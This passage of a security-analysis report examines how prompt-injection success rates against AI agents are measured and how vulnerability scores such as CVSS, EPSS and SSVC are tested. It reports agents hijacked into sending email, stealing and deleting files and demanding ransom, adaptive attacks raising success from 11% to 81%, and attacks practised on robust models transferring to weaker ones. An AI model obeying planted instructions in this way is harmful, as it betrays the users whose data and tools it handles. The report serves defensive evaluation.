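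The program that judges success can distort a rate too. Suppose it recognises a fraction TPR of the real successes and wrongly counts a fraction FPR of the failures. On average, the measured rate will be

Measured rate = TPR × true rate + FPR × (1 − true rate)

In one of the paper's examples, attacks succeed half the time on each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of the answers from each correctly. But the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on each system. False positives distort the measured rate most when successes are rare. If a judge wrongly flagged 1% of failures as successes, a true rate of 0.1% would be measured as about 1.1%, and most of the recorded findings would be false. Tests on agents can avoid much of this error by checking for a concrete result, such as a sent email.

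Success rates also average over harms of very different sizes. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, tried to make an agent carry out five hostile tasks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* (2025) reports an average success rate of 57%. That average doesn't help rank the findings, because the tasks differed widely in both harm and success rate. They ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and demanding a ransom. Running a malicious program was both dangerous and often successful, while stealing files in bulk succeeded less often but would do great damage.

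Success rates are even harder to compare between companies. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in OpenAI's tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injections succeeded in 3.77% of attempts and direct ones from the company's automated red-teaming model in about 0.05%. Each company used its own attackers and test environments, so the 3.77% doesn't show that Sol is safer than Fable 5.1 at coding or more vulnerable at browsing. ATAG's path scores have the same problem because they multiply success rates from different studies.

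### The arithmetic of repeated tries

Suppose that attacks on an agent succeed 1% of the time. If every try has an independent chance *p* of working, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

With p = 0.01 and K = 100, this is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63.

But the same 1% could also mean that the agent always obeys in one situation out of a hundred and never in the others, where a situation is a particular combination of user request, tools and hostile text. Repeating an attack in the same situation then leaves the success rate at 1%, however many times the attacker tries. There are also cases in between.

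| How the 1% arises | One try | 100 tries in the same situation |
|---|---|---|
| Every situation has a 1% chance | 1% | 63% |
| One situation in ten has a 10% chance, the rest none | 1% | 10% |
| One situation in a hundred always gives way, the rest never | 1% | 1% |

For a given average, differences between situations can only lower the result of repeated tries, so the formula gives an upper limit.

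The bottom row is good news for a company whose agent is in one of the 99 safe situations. But an attacker who doesn't care which company's agent they hijack can send one email to each of 100 companies. If the companies' situations are unrelated, the chance of hijacking at least one agent is 63% in all three rows.

A model's settings can change how an attack's success is spread across requests. Chouldechova and colleagues tested 100 harmful requests on two models at different randomness settings. The average success rate of a single try stayed at about 20% except at the highest settings. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 tries rose with randomness, because many requests that had almost no chance of working at low settings had a small chance at higher ones. A test with one try per request would have missed most of this change.

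### Success rates by number of attempts

Several published tests give results for both single and repeated attempts. The last column below applies the independence formula to the single-attempt rate.

| Agent and test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, five hostile tasks | 57% | 80% after 25 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, "very strong" injections | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
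| The same test of Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, using a screen | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.3% | 78% after 200 | Over 99.9% |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.7% | 68% after 200 | 99.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 18% after 200 | 45% |

The first row comes from CAISI. The Opus 4.5 figures come from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan, reported in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. VentureBeat took the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card. The last three rows come from the Fable 5.1 card and use the weaker of its two coding attackers. In those rows, the one-attempt figure is the share of all attempts that worked, and the repeated-attempt figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt worked.

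Repeated attempts raised the success rate in every test, so the situation alone did not determine whether an attack worked. But the rate was always lower, usually by a lot, than it would have been if the attempts were independent. Fable 5.1 resisted all 200 attempts in 9 of 40 coding scenarios, which would be almost impossible if each attempt had a 9.3% chance of succeeding.

In the Opus 4.5 results, the first ten attempts did nearly as well as independent attempts would have. In the situations where all ten failed, the next 90 attempts succeeded at an average rate of about 0.65% each, compared with 4.7% for a first attempt, presumably because the attacker had already succeeded in the easier situations. A team that extrapolated from the first ten attempts would have overestimated how often the next 90 would succeed.

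Successful attacks cluster in certain scenarios, so models can rank differently by the share of attempts that work than by the number of scenarios in which any attempt works. In Anthropic's computer-use test, 2.50% of attempts on Claude Fable 5 worked, spread over 6 of the 14 scenarios. For Opus 5 with step-by-step reasoning switched off, a higher share of attempts worked (3.57%), but in only 4 scenarios. With so few scenarios, either difference could be due to chance.

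A defence can also look strong by one of the two counts and weak by the other. Anthropic's prompt injection probes inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it. They cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate on Opus 5 from 91% of attempts to 18%, but that attacker still succeeded at least once in each of the 40 scenarios. The probes would help a great deal against an outsider with one chance, but much less against one who could try 200 times unnoticed.

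The figures also depend heavily on where the agent works. VentureBeat reports that all 200 attack attempts on Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment failed, even without safeguards. The available comparison for Google is less detailed. The Decoder names Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the rivals that did worse than Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

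None of these tests measures how many attempts a real attacker would get. An attacker who can email an employee could send many messages, though an unusual series of them might attract attention. Someone who has to plant a document in a company's shared folder may get only one chance.

### Attackers who adapt

A static test uses a fixed collection of attacks, usually published before the system under test existed. It can make an agent look much safer than it is.

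CAISI compared existing attacks with new ones developed for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then among the models most resistant to hijacking. The strongest existing attack in AgentDojo, a public test suite, succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute developed the new attacks using some of the tasks in a simulated office. The best new attack succeeded 81% of the time on office tasks they hadn't used during development. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and chat applications, so the attackers hadn't needed to know the exact environment.

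Anthropic's two coding tests show a similar jump. Gray Swan trained both attackers on earlier Claude models and ran them unchanged on the newer ones. The stronger attacker's success rate was 91% on Opus 5, compared with 2.7% for the weaker one, and 19% on Sonnet 5, compared with 0.3%. Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 against the weaker attacker but much less safe against the stronger one.

Defences can fail in the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), tuned attacks beat most of 12 published defences. Anthropic's system card cites the study as a reason not to rely on fixed sets of known attacks.

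Public competitions test what a crowd can find. Gray Swan (2025) ran one with the UK institute for a month in spring 2025, in which contestants tried to get 22 language models to carry out 44 harmful behaviours. They made 1.8 million attempts and succeeded 62,000 times, or 3.4%. That percentage is a poor measure of how safe the models were, because it counts every failed draft on the way to an attack that worked. Contestants had good reason to keep submitting drafts, since a failed attempt took only time.

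A later competition focused on indirect injection. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports more than 250,000 attempts by over 400 people against 13 leading models, in settings that included coding and computer use. Every model was successfully attacked at least once. Attacks succeeded far more often against some models than others, and the more capable models were not always safer. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) wrote the underlying paper, and their co-authors include staff of OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, who had little to gain from exaggerating how easily models break.

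After the competition, the researchers tried the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models were especially likely to work on weaker ones, but attacks that had beaten weaker models worked less often on robust ones. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could therefore practise on the most robust model available. This weakens the case for treating a finding as hard to reach just because an attacker doesn't know the deployment's details.

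The competitions show that determined people can find working attacks, but not how many people would try without a leaderboard or whether the attack text would ever reach a particular company's agent.

### Advantages that testers have

Anthropic calls its coding test "deliberately permissive". The attacker trains on the same scenarios used in the test and gets 200 attempts at each. A real attacker typically doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. In the browser test, Anthropic selected the environments so that the model always encountered the attack, which guaranteed the second condition for an indirect injection, that the agent reads the content.

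An older criticism of security research is that it assumes attackers are more sophisticated than they are. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) contrasted the mathematically optimised attacks common in machine learning research with the cheap, simple methods that attackers use in practice. Microsoft reached a similar conclusion in 2025 after red teaming 100 of its own generative AI products.

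This is a good reason to doubt that a typical criminal would succeed as often as a heavily optimised attack, but a weaker reason for giving a finding lower priority. If simple methods work, more people can use them. The distinction between simple and sophisticated attackers has also become less useful since companies automated the search for sophisticated attacks. Gray Swan's tool and OpenAI's red-teaming model both find attacks without a person working out each one, and criminals could build or buy similar tools.

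Not knowing the target also only partly hinders an attacker. CAISI's office attacks worked in applications they weren't designed for. In Anthropic's browser test, attacks developed against Opus 4.7 succeeded on newer models at rates from 0.28% to 6.04% with safeguards off. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, and one succeeded against Fable 5. Those results are encouraging, but the attackers had not tuned the attacks to the safeguards.

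### What a clean result rules out

With the safeguards on, Fable 5.1 withstood every browser attack in a test of 110 scenarios with 10 attempts at each. If all 1,100 attempts were independent, a true success rate of 0.27% would produce no successes only about 5% of the time, so a higher rate would be unlikely. If the ten attempts in a scenario always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 110 trials, and the corresponding rate would be 2.7%. The right upper limit probably lies between these two rates, and it applies only to attacks like those tested.

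Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far a clean result should change someone's mind. The method compares two hypotheses, one in which the system fails at an unacceptable rate *u* and one in which it fails at an acceptable rate *s*. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the odds in favour of the unacceptable rate are multiplied by

[(1 − u) / (1 − s)]ⁿ

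A clean result on a benchmark of 520 prompts is strong evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. If someone starts out thinking the two hypotheses equally likely, and the unacceptable and acceptable failure rates are 1% and 0.5%, a clean result multiplies the odds of the unacceptable rate by 0.073, and its probability falls from 50% to about 7%. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the multiplier is 0.77, and the probability falls only to about 44%.

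More trials help, up to a point. If the unacceptable failure rate is 1%, 138 clean trials are enough to halve the odds that the system fails at least that often, and 458 are enough to cut them to a tenth. The number of trials needed is inversely proportional to the rate. With a limit of 100,000 trials, a clean result can't halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. An agent that handles millions of emails could still fail many times at that rate.

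Using a better attack can make a failed attempt more informative than running additional trials would. In Kaur's illustration, an attack works on 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of safe ones, so a single failed attempt divides the odds that a system is unsafe by nine. If the attack instead worked on 85% of safe systems, a failed attempt would reduce those odds by only a third. The success rate against unsafe systems is 90% in both cases, so that rate alone doesn't determine how strongly a failed attempt suggests that a system is safe.

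A single reproduced failure shows that the agent can fail in that way, and later clean tests don't disprove that unless the agent has changed. If a red team can't repeat a finding in 20 more tries, the failure is probably uncommon. If the true rate were 4%, 20 independent tries would all miss it 44% of the time.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When failures are too rare to appear in a test, a developer can try to extrapolate. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, use small tests to predict the worst failures among many more queries.

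A normal test records only whether each query produced the harmful behaviour. Jones and colleagues instead estimate the probability that it would, which they call the query's elicitation probability. A jailbreak that failed in the test might still work once in a million tries. The researchers can estimate such small probabilities without a million tries because a language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text. Multiplying the probabilities of the successive pieces in a particular harmful answer gives the probability of that answer.

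Most of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

−log Q(n) = C / nᵏ

where C and k are constants. They estimate the constants from the ten highest probabilities in the test and extend the curve to a larger *n*. In the invented example below, the first two rows come from a test and the rest are forecasts. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the exponent by 0.75.

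| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest expected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | −6 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |

According to the forecast, 100,000 queries will probably include one that works about 400 times as often as the worst query in the test. A developer who saw only the first two rows might conclude that the model was safe.

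The researchers also forecast the chance that at least one of *n* queries succeeds when each gets a single answer. The formula is the same as NIST's for LEV, with queries in place of 30-day periods. They found that this chance can be high even when no single query is likely to succeed.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues took 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and, for each one, had a model write 100,000 queries asking how to make it. They then used 100 to 1,000 of the queries to forecast how bad the worst of 10,000 to 90,000 would be. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was about fiftyfold because some were far off. The forecasts understated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

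The probabilities were often so small that a fiftyfold error would not have changed a decision. A more practical check used one model's complete answers instead of the probability of a single wording. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would work more than half the time. That is accurate enough to decide where to test further, but not to promise that a deployment is safe.

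The main limitation for security is that the test and deployment queries came from the same source. Jones and colleagues did not model attackers who change their queries in response to the model. CAISI's red teamers did this when they raised the success rate from 11% to 81%, and a curve fitted to the old attacks would not have accounted for the new ones. The method suits ordinary users and attackers who repeat a known approach at scale. Applying it to indirect injection would also require a realistic sample of the hostile texts and user requests that an agent will encounter, which few teams have.

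Jones and colleagues point out that tests that search hard for a failure can find behaviour so rare that it would never occur in practice, and can miss common failures by looking in the wrong place. Rarity is a good reason to give a finding low priority when the concern is accidents, but a weaker one when an attacker can copy the exact text that works.

### Access and motive

All these rates measure success after somebody has decided to attack. In most of the agent tests, the hostile text is also already where the agent will read it. Liao and colleagues' comparison for *RedTeamCUA* is a rare exception, because the agent had to find the injection itself in half of it. Even then, the hostile text was already on a site the task required the agent to visit.

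How often an agent encounters hostile text depends on what the business uses it for. A support agent that reads every message from the public gives attackers far more opportunities than an agent that summarises internal reports, even if both run on the same model and obey the same injection 4% of the time. The model's developer can't measure this difference for a team using the agent, but the team can estimate part of it from its own records, such as how many messages from strangers the agent reads in a day.

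Motive is harder to estimate. Gray Swan paid $171,800 in prizes for 62,000 successes, less than $3 each on average, so many contestants probably took part partly for the challenge. A thief would choose targets by their value. The agent CAISI tested was less likely to steal files in bulk than to perform some of the other hostile tasks, but a criminal might accept many failures for one successful bulk theft. Attackers might also ignore an injection that works 80% of the time if it only sends a harmless email.

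Data on real attacks could in principle fill this gap, but defenders seldom detect injections, and none of these studies compares its success rate with what happened to the same agent in real use. A red team can measure how often an agent obeys hostile instructions it has read. Estimating the probability of a successful attack next month also requires knowing how often attackers will try and how often their instructions will reach the agent, and the test doesn't measure either of these.

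## Do the scores put the right findings first?

A team can set its priorities without knowing the exact probability of an attack, as long as the weaknesses that attackers will use are near the top of its list. Most tests of whether scores achieve this have used ordinary software vulnerabilities, because these have public scores and some record of which ones attackers exploited.

### Efficiency and coverage

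The developers of EPSS judge a method by two measures. Efficiency is the share of the vulnerabilities it selects that attackers exploit, and coverage is the share of the exploited vulnerabilities that it selects. Empirical Security acknowledges that these are new names for what statisticians call precision and recall. A team that fixes everything has perfect coverage and very poor efficiency, so a method has to do reasonably well on both. The F1 score combines them:

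F1 = 2 × efficiency × coverage / (efficiency + coverage)

In Empirical Security's data, fixing every CVE with a CVSS score of 7 or more had an efficiency of about 6% and a coverage of about 75%, for an F1 score of about 0.11. The developers of EPSS have published much higher F1 scores for their own system, which *SecScore* (2024) lists as 0.299 for version 1, 0.451 for version 2 and 0.728 for version 3. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) concludes from the published research that EPSS does better than CVSS on both efficiency and coverage.

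For version 5, Empirical Security reports a different measure, which scores how well a model ranks exploited vulnerabilities above the rest. A random ranking would score about 0.025 and a perfect one 1. On data from May 4, 2026, version 4 scored 0.514 and version 5 scored 0.633. These scores aren't comparable with the F1 scores, so they don't show that version 4 was worse than version 3.

All of these results come from people who built the system and tested it on data that outsiders can't see. A member of the EPSS interest group, writing for CERT/CC, calls the published metrics "fairly good" but the process "opaque," because members know no more about the model than any visitor to its website. Even imperfect outside tests are therefore worth having.

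### Four systems and 600 Microsoft vulnerabilities

Koscinski and colleagues scored each of the 600 vulnerabilities that Microsoft disclosed in its monthly updates from April to July 2024 with CVSS, EPSS, CISA's earlier version of SSVC, and the Exploitability Index. The Exploitability Index uses a vulnerability's description and the product's history to estimate the likelihood of exploitation. Two of the researchers had built this index, which is different from the one Microsoft publishes under the same name.

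Correlations between the systems' rankings were mostly weak, with a few moderate ones. The researchers divided each scale into equal bands and calculated Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance. Between different systems, it ranged from −0.01 to 0.03. Kappa overstates the disagreement because the scales measure different things, so the correlations are a fairer test. CVSS put more than half of the vulnerabilities in its top three occupied bands, while EPSS put four there. Two such systems would rarely choose the same band even if they ranked every vulnerability in the same order.

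Only 5 vulnerabilities appeared in the top 100 of all four systems. Ties make this figure hard to interpret. So many vulnerabilities had the same CVSS score that a request for the top 20 returned 198 of them. SSVC returned 279 when the researchers assumed that an attack would have a high impact on the organisation's mission and the public. If the other two systems contributed about 100 each, four random lists of these lengths would share two or three vulnerabilities, which is not much worse than five.

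Because disagreement alone doesn't show which system is right, the researchers looked at the 13 vulnerabilities in their sample that were in the KEV catalogue. CVSS gave 12 of them a score of 7 or more, but it did the same for more than half of the sample, so a team that fixed everything with such a score would have fixed at least 25 vulnerabilities for each one in the catalogue. EPSS had the opposite problem, giving nine of the 13 a score below 0.1 and only one a higher score. The other three had no score yet.

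When the researchers assumed a medium impact on the mission and the public, SSVC's top category held just eight vulnerabilities, all of them in the catalogue. This is weaker evidence for SSVC than it seems, because they had used the catalogue to answer its question about exploitation. Even with that information, SSVC put five of the 13 in its lowest category when they assumed a low impact.

Thirteen cases are too few to settle much. CVSS did worse in an older, larger case-control study by Allodi and Massacci. They estimated that fixing vulnerabilities with high base scores would reduce risk by about 4%, no better than picking them at random. Fixing those with a public proof of concept could reduce risk by up to 45%, and fixing those in criminals' ready-made attack kits by up to 80%.

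### Is 0.5 a fair threshold?

Koscinski and colleagues ran a larger test of EPSS on all 1,226 vulnerabilities in the KEV catalogue. They checked each vulnerability's score at the start of every month from May 2021 to December 2024, stopping when CISA added it to the catalogue. Only 244 (19.9%) had ever reached 0.5, and 8.3% had reached 0.9. Another 275 (22.4%) had no score before CISA listed them. The researchers concluded that EPSS is unreliable as the only basis for predicting exploitation.

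The choice of 0.5 is debatable because an EPSS score is a probability, and an accurate forecast can be well below 0.5. Suppose EPSS gives 1,000 vulnerabilities a score of 0.1 and attackers exploit 100 of them in the next month. The forecast was exactly right, and a team that fixed all 1,000 would have found exploited vulnerabilities at more than twice the average rate. But this test would count all 100 as failures because they scored below 0.5.

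The test also included only vulnerabilities that ended up in the catalogue, so it measured coverage but not efficiency. A system that gave every CVE a score of 0.9 would have got a perfect result. A better comparison would take the same share of all CVEs from each system, such as the top-scoring 5%, and count how many had been exploited.

Empirical Security's *EPSS*, a page about effort and coverage, treats the threshold as a choice for each organisation. Lowering it catches more exploited vulnerabilities but means more work. The right threshold can also change between versions, as it did when version 4 added malware data. The page is a general explanation, not a reply to Koscinski and colleagues, but on this view their threshold of 0.5 is only one possible trade-off between effort and coverage. Their table has no results for lower thresholds, which many teams would find more useful.

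Two things may explain why 22.4% had no score. EPSS can't score a vulnerability that has no CVE entry, so it couldn't score any that attackers used before publication until after those attacks had begun. EPSS may also have scored some that the monthly samples missed, because a vulnerability published and listed within the same month would never appear in them. Of the 951 that did have an earlier score in the samples, 26% reached 0.5.

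Most of the scores also came from older models. The catalogue already had 984 entries by August 2023, about six months after Jacobs and colleagues described version 3. For most of the 1,226, the test therefore relied on versions 1 and 2, which had much lower F1 scores, or on the first few months of version 3, so the result is weak evidence of how well version 5 performs.

The test may have made EPSS look better than it is. CISA can add a vulnerability to its list of exploited vulnerabilities long after the attacks begin, and a score that rose in the meantime would count as an early warning. Even allowing for these objections, a team that waits until EPSS rates exploitation as more likely than not will usually wait too long.

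### The Ukrainian power grid

In December 2015, attackers cut off electricity to as many as 225,000 customers in Ukraine for about three hours. Hellsten and colleagues compared scoring systems on a simplified reconstruction of the network, which they based on public reports because the power company had never published its exact configuration. They collected 659 vulnerability records from 12 systems and 27 software products, and scored them with CVSS, EPSS, SSVC and IronMiner. IronMiner is a commercial threat score owned by Lockheed Martin, which employs three of the six authors.

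The EPSS and IronMiner rankings of the records had a correlation of 0.77, where 1 means identical rankings and around 0 means unrelated ones. This isn't surprising, since both systems try to predict exploitation, and IronMiner's designers trained it to predict which CVEs are in the KEV catalogue. Both correlated only moderately with CVSS. SSVC generally correlated weakly with all the others.

Versions 2 and 3 of CVSS ranked the records similarly, with correlations of 0.86 for exploitability and 0.82 for impact. But for the 113 records with scores from both versions, the base scores differed by 1.5 points on average and by as much as 5.7. Two teams that each fixed everything above 7 could end up with quite different lists if they used different versions.

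For the same 113 records, the median EPSS score was 0.03. Hellsten and colleagues thought a 30-day forecast was too short for industrial equipment, so they converted it to a year:

Yearly probability = 1 − (1 − EPSS)^(365/30)

Converting the monthly scores to yearly ones raised the median to 0.35. Across all 659 records, the median rose from 0.04 to 0.40. The conversion is essentially NIST's LEV formula with a score that stays the same all year, which the researchers admit is a naive assumption. It makes the problem look more urgent but can't change the order of the list, because a vulnerability with a higher monthly score always has a higher yearly one.

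SSVC barely ranked the records. It marked 621 of the 659 "Track", its lowest category, which means the organisation can wait for its normal updates. It marked 9 "Track*", 27 "Attend" and 2 "Act". This would be very helpful if the 38 records above "Track" included the flaws that mattered most. If they didn't, an organisation following SSVC would leave some of those flaws until its normal updates.

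The study shows that the scores disagree, but not which of them would have led the company to stop the attack. It might be impossible to find out from vulnerability scores alone. The attackers began with phishing emails, took control of the system that manages user accounts, and eventually opened the circuit breakers through the operators' own software. Some of those steps don't require a flaw with a CVE number, so no ranking of CVEs would include them. The same problem arises when an agent obeys a planted instruction and misuses a tool it has permission to use.

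Hellsten and colleagues suggest combining the scores, for example with this formula:

Priority = CVSS × (SSVC / 10) × (1 + EPSS)

The formula assigns 2 to the SSVC category "Track", 5 to "Track*", 8 to "Attend" and 10 to "Act". A flaw marked "Track" with a CVSS score of 9.8 and an EPSS score of 0.9 would have a priority of 3.7, lower than the 5.1 for a flaw marked "Act" with a CVSS score of 5 and an EPSS score of 0.01. The numbers chosen for the SSVC categories largely determine the result, since they can change it fivefold while EPSS can at most double it. The researchers describe the formula as a heuristic and leave testing it to later work. Koscinski and colleagues doubt that combining scores helps, because systems that measure different things may only add noise to one another. Neither group tested its position against attacks.

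### The same flaw, scored twice

All these comparisons treat a CVSS score as a fixed property of a vulnerability. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2024), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 people who use CVSS at work to score four security problems each. The researchers chose common types of problem that experts had said were difficult, and focused on three metrics: attack vector, user interaction and scope.

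One problem was a flaw in Adobe Acrobat that a hostile PDF could trigger. FIRST's scored examples give the attack vector as local, but about 40% of the participants chose network, often because the file would probably arrive by email. Changing this one answer raises the score from 7.8 to 8.8.

Participants did worse on scope. For each of the five flaws used to test it, about 60% said the scope was unchanged and 40% said it had changed. "Unchanged" was correct for only three of the flaws, so the answers seem to have had little to do with the flaw. One participant wrote that asking ten people would get you "10 coin tosses". Anyone who chose both network and a changed scope for the Acrobat flaw would have scored it 9.6, or "Critical", instead of 7.8. Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database also disagreed about scope for EchoLeak. FIRST removed the metric in version 4.0, but many older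 scores are still in use.

The user interaction question is the closest to indirect prompt injection. In stored cross-site scripting, an attacker saves hostile code on a website, and it runs in the browser of anyone who visits the page. FIRST counts the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of the participants did. Assessors could similarly disagree about whether the question an employee had to ask Copilot in EchoLeak counts as user interaction, and their decision would change Microsoft's score by more than a point.

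Nine months later, 59 of the participants scored two of the same problems again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity rating, for example from "Medium" to "High". The share is high partly because each person had two chances to change a rating.

| Problem | People who scored it twice | Changed severity |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cross-site scripting | 32 | 41% |
| Web server reveals its version | 32 | 34% |
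| Adobe Acrobat flaw | 27 | 44% |
| Missing protection on a browser cookie | 27 | 56% |

Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed. The problems were harder than average, and two involved a missing precaution, which some participants didn't consider a vulnerability. Participants also had only a short written description to work from, so the rate for everyday scoring may be lower. Still, Spring and colleagues treated CVSS scores as accurate to within half a point, and many of these disagreements are larger.

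People who had used CVSS for longer didn't seem to score any better, but those who used the official documents during scoring did somewhat better. About 30% of participants had never read those documents. Most participants knew that scores varied from person to person and still found CVSS useful. That is reasonable for someone describing a flaw to a customer, but less so for someone deciding between flaws scored 7.8 and 8.8.

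AIVSS requires all the CVSS judgements plus ten more, such as whether an agent's behaviour "varies widely". If people disagree about whether a PDF arrives over a network, they will probably disagree about some of the ten added judgements too.

### Scores for attacks on language models

In *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024) tested whether existing scoring systems can distinguish between attacks on language models. They scored 56 published attacks in seven groups, including jailbreaks, prompt injections and poisoned training data. They used CVSS, SSVC, DREAD and the OWASP Risk Rating, the last two of which rely on ratings from 0 to 10.

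Many of the inputs hardly varied. The attack vector in CVSS was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and 53 had a public proof of concept under SSVC. Nearly all of DREAD's damage ratings were 7, 8 or 9. Attack complexity was the only CVSS input that varied noticeably within the groups. Mansour Bahar and Wazan conclude that the existing systems are inadequate for these attacks and suggest adding success rates and more levels for complexity.

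The evidence for that conclusion is thin, partly because language models did the scoring. GPT-4o, a version of Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI each rated every attack, and the researchers reviewed the models' reasoning and averaged the ratings. Averaging pulls scores towards the middle, which reduces the variation that the study set out to measure. The researchers also influenced the variation directly: when GPT-4o gave two attacks identical ratings, they asked it for distinct ones, and it changed some of its ratings.

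In a check of the method on nine ordinary vulnerabilities with published ratings, the models' answers matched every CVSS input for seven but every SSVC input for only one. Some of the final CVSS scores are also wrong. Two jailbreaks have identical inputs but scores of 7.5 and 7.1, although a fixed formula would give them the same score. Another has a score of 5.4 where the formula gives 3.7.

Scores can vary even when their inputs vary little. The eight attacks that poison a model or plant a hidden trigger in it had CVSS scores from 5.3 to 9.3. An input that never varies can also be correct. Attacks on an online model arrive over a network, so "network" is the right value even though it doesn't help rank them.

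The attacks also came from research papers, and the study didn't score any of them in a specific deployment. A prompt injection would have received the same score against a chatbot with no tools as against an agent that can send money. The missing variation may come from differences between deployments, including whether an attacker could reach the flaw.

### Attack graphs against human attackers

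Methods that trace an attacker's path do take the deployment into account. Testing them requires a set of predictions about a network and someone to attack that network.

*Empirical Analysis of System-Level Vulnerability Metrics through Actual Attacks* (Holm, Ekstedt and Andersson, 2012) tested 18 ways of combining the CVSS scores of a system's vulnerabilities against the time attackers took to break in. The data covered 34 successful attacks from an international defence exercise with more than 100 participants. CVSS data alone didn't accurately reflect the time, but metrics that used more of the data did better than those that considered only a system's most severe vulnerability. The results suggest that several moderate flaws can matter more than the one with the highest score, which teams usually list first. However, the metrics summarised whole systems and didn't trace attack paths,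 and the study left out attacks that failed.

In *An empirical test of the accuracy of an attack graph analysis tool*, Sommestad and Sandström (2015) tested MulVAL itself. They knew of no earlier test of an attack-graph tool against real attack attempts. In November 2012, they set up networks for eight fictitious organisations, with 199 target machines and scripts that imitated office workers who clicked every link and opened every attachment. They scanned the machines with a commercial vulnerability scanner, and MulVAL used the results to predict which machines an outsider could take over completely. Two teams of Swedish security specialists then attacked the networks for 48 hours with publicly available tools.

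| MulVAL's prediction | Machines | Taken over | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover possible | 80 | 6 | 8% |
| Takeover impossible | 119 | 34 | 29% |

The attackers were more than three times as likely to take over a machine that MulVAL had ruled out as one it had not. A team that used these predictions to decide what could wait would have postponed work on 34 of the 40 machines the attackers took over.

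Sommestad and Sandström traced the misses to two causes. First, the scanner had failed to report the flaw that the attackers used on each of the 34 machines. When the researchers added those flaws by hand, MulVAL correctly predicted only 7 more takeovers. Second, its rules left out remote attacks that give full control immediately, which these flaws allowed. For the other 27 machines, it therefore predicted that an attacker could run programs with an ordinary user's privileges but not take full control.

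With both problems corrected, MulVAL predicted all 40 takeovers. But when the researchers counted any ability to run programs as a success, it also flagged the vast majority of the machines the attackers never took over. MulVAL's reasoning was sound, but it had gone from missing most of the successful attacks to predicting far too many. It also found 495,360 attack paths, more than anyone could review without ranking them.

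The test has limits. The 74 machines that MulVAL flagged but the teams failed to take over may still have been exploitable, since two days may have been too short. The networks were also far more vulnerable than a normal company's. And the 40 takeovers weren't independent, because the attackers used a single Windows flaw to compromise 24 machines. If the scanner had reported that flaw and MulVAL had modeled what it allowed, the table would look very different, which is a good reason not to treat the 29% as a typical error rate.

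Incomplete input doesn't fully excuse the method, because an attack graph always depends on the data it is given. Supporters of attack graphs recommend automatic scanners as the source, but Sommestad and Sandström cite earlier research in which scanners detected only about half of a network's vulnerabilities. An automated red team supplies the same kind of input for an AI agent, and it will also miss some vulnerabilities.

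The study tested only whether MulVAL could distinguish possible attacks from impossible ones. It didn't test the probabilities that Singhal and Ou or Wang and colleagues calculate, which depend on the same facts plus estimates for every step.

For agents, neither ATAG nor AIVSS came with even this kind of test. Zha and colleagues confirmed their tool chains without having anyone attack an agent.

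Sommestad and Sandström's design would suit agents well. A team could record which findings a method rates as out of reach, give testers who haven't seen the ratings a few days to attack the agent from outside, and count how many of those findings the testers reach.

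## How long does a finding stay out of reach?

A few days of attacks on an agent can show which findings an outsider could reach that week. A finding rated as hard to reach may wait in the queue for a year, while attackers get better tools and the company changes the agent. Security specialists disagree about how long to trust such a rating.

The argument for waiting is that no team can fix everything, so it makes sense to put off fixing the findings attackers are least likely to reach. The rating only has to stay accurate until someone reviews the finding again. EPSS, for example, forecasts only 30 days ahead.

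By contrast, Cloud Security Alliance's *The "AI Vulnerability Storm"* (2026), a guide for security chiefs released in May, argues that AI has reduced the cost of an attack and the skill it requires so quickly that existing patch cycles and risk metrics no longer fit. It also predicts several more waves of AI-discovered vulnerabilities. On this view, a rating could be wrong within a few months.

### Hours from disclosure to attack

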